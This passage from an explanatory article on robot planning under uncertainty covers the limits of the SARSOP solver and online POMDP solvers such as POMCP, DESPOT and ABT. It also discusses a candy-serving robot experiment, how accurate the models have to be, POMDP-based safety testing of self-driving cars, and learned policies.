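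When the system needed all four components to work, the agents' policies cost on average 0.3% more than SARSOP's. When one working component was enough, they cost on average 10.3% more, and the best of them cost 6.3% more. With this much redundancy, the cheapest plan is to maintain two components and let the other two fail, which requires the agents to coordinate. The agents' policies still cost much less than a tuned inspection schedule, which cost 39% more than SARSOP's.

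SARSOP ran for 48 hours on each system without its bounds meeting, so the baseline policies may not be optimal. For the system that needs one working component, SARSOP's policy cost 50.41 and the lower bound was 43.67, so an optimal policy might cost up to 13% less. For the system that needs two, it might cost up to 18% less. If better policies exist, the agents' shortfall is larger than reported. But a learning method that controlled all four components together came within 1% of SARSOP's cost on the first system, which suggests that SARSOP's policy there was close to optimal and the bound was loose.

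Four components was also the largest system that SARSOP could handle. With three conditions and three actions per component, this system has 81 joint states and 81 joint actions. A fifth component would raise both to 243. It would also triple the number of joint observations, so each backup would have to consider nine times as many action-observation pairs, with vectors three times as long.

*Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) describes SARSOP as usually considered the best offline solver with an error guarantee, and as a common benchmark for online solvers on small and medium problems. The paper's own offline solver came close to SARSOP on such problems and could also handle larger and continuous ones. *Neural Value Iteration* (2025) reports SARSOP scores on only two of six benchmarks, those with 13 and 16 actions, which appear to be versions of Rock Sample with 8 and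 11 rocks. SARSOP had the best score on the larger of the two, but has no scores on what appear to be the versions with 15 and 20 rocks. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) applies SARSOP to a mixed-observability model to decide when to announce a new estimate of a task's completion time.

### Where SARSOP runs out

SARSOP needs finite lists of states, actions and observations, with a probability for every transition and observation. Most quantities in robotics are continuous, so users must first divide them into cells. An arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million states, and halving the spacing multiplies that by 64. Just loading the model and initializing the solver can take many hours, according to *Neural Value Iteration*, which did not count this time toward its time limits.

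Memory is also a constraint, because the solver stores a policy for every situation it expects the robot to meet. Bouton and colleagues reached this limit on a problem in which a drone must cross a grid without a ground agent detecting it. The larger version has only 2,402 states, a fifth as many as their Rock Sample, but the drone sees only the cells around it, so its belief usually spreads over many possible positions of the agent. The policy grew to 41,799 α-vectors, or about 100 million numbers, and reached the memory limit after three and a half hours, when the gap was still 0.019 against a target of 0.01.

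SARSOP computes a policy for one initial belief and one model, so it has to run again if a corridor closes or a sensor degrades. Each backup also tries every action, so planning slows as the number of actions grows. Kurniawati notes that most solvers, online and offline, work well only with up to about 100 actions, which is too few for fine control of several joints at once.

### Planning during execution

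Online solvers avoid storing a large policy by planning only from the robot's current belief. An early one, RTDP-Bel, looks one step ahead for each action and estimates the values of the resulting beliefs from a table, or from a heuristic if the table has no entry yet. It then takes the best action and updates the table. To keep the table small, it rounds beliefs so that similar ones share an entry. Kurniawati reports that it performed comparably to PBVI and HSVI2 on larger benchmarks such as Tag and Rock Sample, so α-vectors were not essential for good results there. That comparison did not include SARSOP. Because RTDP-Bel rounds beliefs, its table gives no guaranteed bounds on the value.

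POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states. It needs only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward, so the state space can be very large or even continuous. It runs many simulations from the current belief and builds a tree of what happened. After a history h of actions and observations, it tries the action with the highest value of

V(h, a) + c √( log N(h) / N(h, a) )

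Here V(h, a) is the average reward after taking action a at history h, N(h) is the number of visits to h, and N(h, a) is the number of times the search tried a there. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new history, a simple fixed policy called the rollout policy chooses the remaining actions.

A poor rollout policy can make POMCP underestimate good plans for a long time. In the two-door problem, a rollout that picks at random among the four actions goes through the wrong door as often as the right one, and is worth about −30 at every belief. POMCP's first estimates of the value of looking therefore average about −29, although the true value is 3.8. Stopping is worth 0, so the search has to keep trying looking, even though it seems much worse, until it finds the plan that makes looking worthwhile.

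DESPOT limits the tree in a different way. It samples a fixed set of random scenarios in advance and considers every action, but only the observations that occur in those scenarios. In Homecare, with 9 actions and 928 observations, a full tree has about 580 billion beliefs at a depth of three steps. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has at most 364,500 at that depth. Hsu and Lee, who helped develop DESPOT, told NUS Computing (2022) that it runs in real time on their robot vehicle and has a mathematical performance guarantee. Sampling can still miss rare dangers, since an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from all 500 scenarios about 61% of the time.

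POMCP discards its tree after every step, whereas ABT keeps it and reuses values from nearby beliefs. ABT also backs up values along the path after each simulation, so it chooses actions in later simulations from better estimates. Kurniawati writes that this makes ABT much faster than POMCP when similar beliefs call for similar actions, as is common in robotics. ABT can also handle a model that changes gradually while the robot is working, because it can repair an existing plan.

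With an online planner such as POMCP, the robot has to plan while it acts, and the quality of each decision depends on how much time it has. With a SARSOP policy, it only has to update its belief and compare the stored vectors. Extra planning time doesn't always help much. In *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025), a simulated robot had to get through a three-dimensional maze with poor information about its position. POMCP succeeded in 10% of runs with two seconds per step and 13% with ten seconds. The paper's new solver succeeded in 71% with one second and 94% with fifteen.

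Newer online solvers also handle problems far too large for SARSOP. *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025) tests solvers on a version of Rock Sample with two rovers, 20 rocks, a 20 × 20 grid and 625 joint actions. The problem has about 170 billion states, so a single ordinary α-vector would need more than a terabyte. The paper's solver, VOPP, earned more reward than POMCP and HyP-DESPOT, a parallel version of DESPOT, at every planning time from 0.01 to 1 second per step.

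## Do robots need to plan over their own uncertainty?

Instead of planning over beliefs, many robots use a method that takes less computation. They estimate the most likely state, plan as if the estimate were correct, and replan if something goes wrong. Kurniawati argues that this makes them less robust. A policy over beliefs accounts for what the robot will know later, so the robot can weigh gathering information against finishing the task, and sometimes find one action that does both. She expects this to matter most in cluttered or confined spaces, where few possible movements succeed.

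*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives examples of such actions. A self-driving car slows down at a junction without traffic lights to give itself time to learn what other road users intend. A robot arm pushing an irregular object learns from its first pushes where the centre of mass is, which makes later pushes more effective. Replanning after each observation might not produce these actions, because their benefit comes from what the robot learns. The same is true of the detour in Underwater Navigation.

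"There's no such thing as perfect sensors," Kurniawati says in ANU School of Computing's *From Melbourne to Dublin* (2026), adding that a robot's understanding of how the world behaves is also wrong in places. The hidden state can even include a person. In ANU School of Computing's *Robot co-pilots to make helicopter rescue faster, safer* (2021), she describes a planned software co-pilot that would adjust its suggestions to the pilot's fatigue and willingness to take risks. She also aims to test machines that other people build. SmartSat CRC's *Professor Hanna Kurniawati* lists "the assurance of autonomous systems", which means establishing that they are safe enough to use, among the applications of her research.

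### The candy-serving robot

Her survey's main example of a physical robot served candy at two conferences in 2018. *POMDP-Based Candy Server* (Hoerger, Song and colleagues, 2019), which she co-wrote, describes an arm with six joints that had to pick up a cup from a table, scoop candy into it from a box, and put it back without spilling. The team did not calibrate the camera's position relative to the robot. The estimated position of the cup was off by about 3 cm on average, roughly the cup's radius. Visitors could also move the cup while the arm was reaching for it.

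The planner was the online solver ABT, so the experiment is evidence for planning over beliefs but not for SARSOP.

Hoerger and colleagues split the task into four POMDPs. In the one for picking up the cup, the robot's basic actions were turning one joint by a fixed amount in either direction, opening or closing the gripper, and scanning the table. The reward was 1,750 for a successful grasp, with penalties of 250 for a collision, 50 for a scan and 3 for each movement. A scan was therefore penalized as much as about 17 small movements, so the robot had reason to scan only when the information was worth that much. It planned its next step while carrying out the current one, which kept pauses below 0.1 seconds.

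Over seven days the robot attempted the whole task about 150 times and succeeded in 98% of the runs. The team then tested the picking stage separately. A run counted as a success if the robot picked up the cup, even after failed attempts.

| Picking test | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cup stays still | 20 | 20 |
| Cup moved twice | 20 | 19 |
| Cup moved four times | 20 | 20 |
| Cup moved six times | 20 | 18 |
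| One obstacle | 20 | 19 |
| Three obstacles | 20 | 19 |
| Cup moved once, planner without macro-actions | 5 | 0 |
| RRTConnect, cup stays still | 20 | 7 |

The paper gives the moved-cup results as percentages, which imply three failures in 80 runs, but its text mentions two failures in 20 runs, possibly referring only to the runs with six moves. In both failures with obstacles, the robot knocked over a carton. The team had left obstacles out of the belief to keep the problem small, and instead enlarged each one by the average position error.

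RRTConnect is a standard motion planner that finds a collision-free path when the positions are known. It planned one path to the cup's most likely position, and the robot tried to grasp the cup there. The difference between 20 successes and 7 is far too large to be luck. The robot that succeeded all 20 times may still fail sometimes, since a robot that fails one time in ten would succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. Kurniawati's survey cites this result as 100% against 35% and links it to the conference demonstration, but the result comes from the separate test with a stationary cup.

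### Would looking again have been enough?

RRTConnect didn't maintain a belief, look again as the arm approached, or retry. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of planning over beliefs from the benefit of reacting to new information. The missing control is a robot that scans, plans a path to the most likely position, scans again on the way, and starts over after a failed grasp.

Much of that control was already built into the belief planner as macro-actions, prewritten routines that the planner can choose as if they were single actions. One routine scanned the table and then used an ordinary motion planner to bring the gripper near the cup. The other tried a grasp and scanned again if it failed. Without these routines, the robot failed all five runs in which someone moved the cup. It never scanned, because the benefit of a scan came too many small joint movements later for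 the search to reach. So the team had to write in part of the behaviour that belief planning is supposed to discover. They did not test the same routines in a fixed loop without a belief planner.

There is some reason to think such a loop would do worse. An uncalibrated camera may be wrong in the same direction every time, in which case another scan repeats the error. In the team's video, the robot nudges the cup with its gripper a few times before closing the gripper. Neither macro-action prescribes this nudging, which reduces the uncertainty about where the cup is relative to the hand.

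Lauri and colleagues describe an experiment by Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa that has a better control. A robot hand pushed and grasped objects using touch sensors, and a full POMDP policy did better than a heuristic called QMDP. QMDP also uses beliefs, but it assumes the robot will know the true state after its next action, so gathering information has no value in its calculations. If the two-door robot could also wait, with a penalty of 0.5 compared with 1 for looking, QMDP would make it wait forever.

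SARSOP has produced similar behaviour on a smaller problem. Lauri and colleagues report that Horowitz and Burdick used it to plan how a robot could locate a small object, such as a nut, by pushing it before grasping it. Horowitz and Burdick kept the number of states manageable by using a fine grid near the object's estimated position and a coarse one farther away.

### How good does the model have to be?

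Engineers rarely know a POMDP's transition and observation probabilities exactly, but Kurniawati argues that a rough model is often enough. For example, the candy robot's probabilities were very rough estimates from a small amount of data. She also cites work by Karkus, Hsu and Lee on learning a model and a policy together, in which the policies performed well even though the learned models were often wrong.

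Setting the rewards took more work. Hoerger and colleagues found that the exact values mattered little, but their relative sizes could need tuning by hand. They also added penalties only to guide the search, such as a penalty of 700 for not reopening the gripper after a failed grasp. Kurniawati says that rewards are easier to set if they describe only what is desirable, but the solver then has to find good plans without such guidance. Some machines, such as the heavy hydraulic equipment and soft robots that Lauri and colleagues mention, are hard to model at all.

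Critics also often object to the Markov assumption, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Kurniawati answers that the policy still uses the robot's whole history, because the belief summarizes it, and that control engineers routinely make the same assumption. This answer is right as long as the state includes everything that connects one sensor reading to the next.

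Suppose the sensor in the two-door problem is right 85% of the time, but repeats its first reading however often the robot looks. After three identical readings, a robot that treats them as independent is more than 99% sure which door is safe, but the chance that it is right is still 85%. It goes through that door and gets a reward of −8.4 on average, when its model predicted 3.8.

One of the candy robot's failures was similar. A scan placed the cup far from its true position, and the robot reached for the wrong place and pushed the cup off the table. In the robot's model, readings were spread evenly within a limited range around the true position, so an error this large had zero probability.

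A designer who suspects such a fault can add it to the hidden state. The robot then tracks the probability that its sensor is unreliable and can plan actions to check. This approach is called Bayesian reinforcement learning, and Lauri and colleagues consider it suitable when only a handful of parameters are unknown. Kurniawati warns that a naive version is often far too large for current solvers. The approach also doesn't help with faults that nobody thought to include.

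### The cost of planning

Kurniawati points out in a survey that planning under uncertainty is computationally hard whether or not the problem is modelled as a POMDP. Even planning a path for a single point in three dimensions is PSPACE-hard if its control and position are uncertain. This is a fair defence of POMDPs, but it is a worst-case result, and a method that needs less computation may still be good enough for most of the tasks a robot meets.

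The larger practical problem is looking far enough ahead. Hoerger and colleagues write that online solvers generally perform well up to 10 or 15 steps ahead, while Kurniawati says that robot tasks can easily require 30 or more. Solvers also simulate huge numbers of steps. For a robot with complicated dynamics, each simulated step may require solving differential equations, and Kurniawati told ANU School of Computing that this can become a bottleneck. She and her colleagues have reduced the computation by running most simulations on faster, approximate models and only a few on the accurate model.

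Her keynote at a major robotics conference in 2025 was about long-horizon planning, according to ANU School of Computing's *ANU experts recognised at world’s largest robotics conference* (2025). Her group, RDL Lab, published a method in 2023 for generating macro-actions automatically, which would address the candy robot's dependence on handwritten ones. Another 2023 paper, by Kim, Karunanayake and Kurniawati, changes the planner's objective to balance reward against staying close to a given reference policy. The solver can then average over the actions that the reference policy suggests instead of comparing every possible action. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, the 2025 solver that did far better than POMCP in a simulated maze, develops this idea. The reference policy has to be reasonable, however, because one that almost never looks will make the planner less likely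 to look.

### Safety and assurance

A policy with a high expected reward can still cause a rare disaster. A larger penalty makes the disaster less likely but doesn't set a limit on how often it happens. Constrained POMDPs do set such a limit, but Lauri and colleagues report that they have had only a few robotic applications, partly because solving them takes a lot of computation. They also note that a policy computed this way is safe only with respect to the model, which may differ from the real task.

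Kurniawati's assurance work instead tests the finished machine from the outside. Higher Education Whisperer's *Testing the Saftey of Smart Cars* (2025) reports on a talk by her co-author Ivan Ang about the usual test of automatic braking, in which a dummy on a string moves into the car's path at a fixed speed and direction. *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (Cai Huang and Kurniawati, 2021) replaces the dummy with a simulated pedestrian who tries to get hit. The pedestrian does not know how the car's software makes decisions, so a POMDP planner chooses the path. The planner starts from a crossing that ended safely and looks for a similar one that ends in a collision.

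The car's score is the average distance between the safe paths and the colliding ones. A high score means a pedestrian would have to behave quite differently to be hit. In simulation, scores rose as collision rates fell. A full assessment took less than 25 minutes on a desktop computer, so a manufacturer could repeat it after every software update.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati also proved a bound. If the distances have mean δ and variance v, the probability that a distance is no more than a small margin η is at most

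(v + 2ηδ) / (v + δ²)

For a mean of 2 m and a margin of 0.1 m, this is 15% if the variance is 0.25 m² and 40% if it is 2 m². Two cars with the same score can therefore have very different guarantees. Taking more samples only improves the estimate of the mean. It doesn't reduce the variance of the individual distances, as the paper argues it does. The score is more convincing for comparing cars than for measuring how safe one is.

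Ang and Kurniawati (2024), in *A POMDP Approach for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*, used a related method to rank cars with the same hardware but different software. In one scenario, their ranking for collisions with other vehicles matched that of the Carla Leaderboard, a benchmark for driving software in simulation. The car itself does not have to plan over beliefs for these tests to work, and one of the controllers in the 2021 experiments was learned.

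### Policies learned from data

The strongest case against explicit beliefs is that a robot may not need them to handle hidden state. A neural network with memory can learn its own summary of past actions and observations. It can work directly from camera images, and nobody has to specify transition or observation probabilities. In principle it can match any policy over beliefs, because such a policy is also a rule for choosing actions from the history. Robot foundation models, large networks trained on many tasks and often many kinds of robot, generally turn images and instructions into movements without computing an explicit belief. Many early ones used only the latest images, though, so they had little memory.

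It is less clear that training will teach a network when to gather information. A robot that learns by trial and error has to look before it can learn how much looking helps, and in the two-door problem random actions rarely include several looks in a row. A robot that learns from human demonstrations may have no examples of searching to copy, because a person who can already see the cup doesn't search for it.

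In her survey, Kurniawati writes that networks with a POMDP's structure built in have generalized better than earlier ones that learned a policy directly. But the networks she cites date from 2015 to 2020, so her comparison is weak evidence about today's much larger models, which have far more experience to learn from.

Learning and belief planning can also work together. Lauri and colleagues describe a system by Garg, Hsu and Lee in which DESPOT planned grasps for a set of objects and a network learned to imitate them. The network also worked on objects that were not in its training data. A robot using such a network doesn't have to plan over beliefs while it works, although the network learned from a planner that did. The Differentiable Algorithm Network trains a model through the planner that will use it, which can make the model more useful for planning than an accurate one would be.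 In 2025, Kurniawati's group published POSGGym, a library of environments for planning and learning with several agents under partial observability.

Some learned policies do estimate uncertainty. RobotToday's *Award-Winning Researcher Trains Robots to Make Educated Guesses* describes Diff-DAgger, a method by Yen-Ling Kuo's group at the University of Virginia that helps robots recognize uncertainty during unfamiliar tasks. This uncertainty is about whether the robot's training has prepared it for the situation. The robot can use it to decide when to be careful, but not to work out where the cup might be or which movement would help find it.

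Explicit beliefs are also easier to inspect. Rahul Shome, a roboticist at ANU, told ANU School of Computing that a planning system can explain why it does one thing over another, while systems such as language models tend to be less transparent. With a belief planner, an engineer can check the probability of each state and the estimated value of each action. If the robot with the repeating sensor went through the wrong door, its records would show a belief above 99% after three identical readings, and the engineer would know to check whether those readings were independent.
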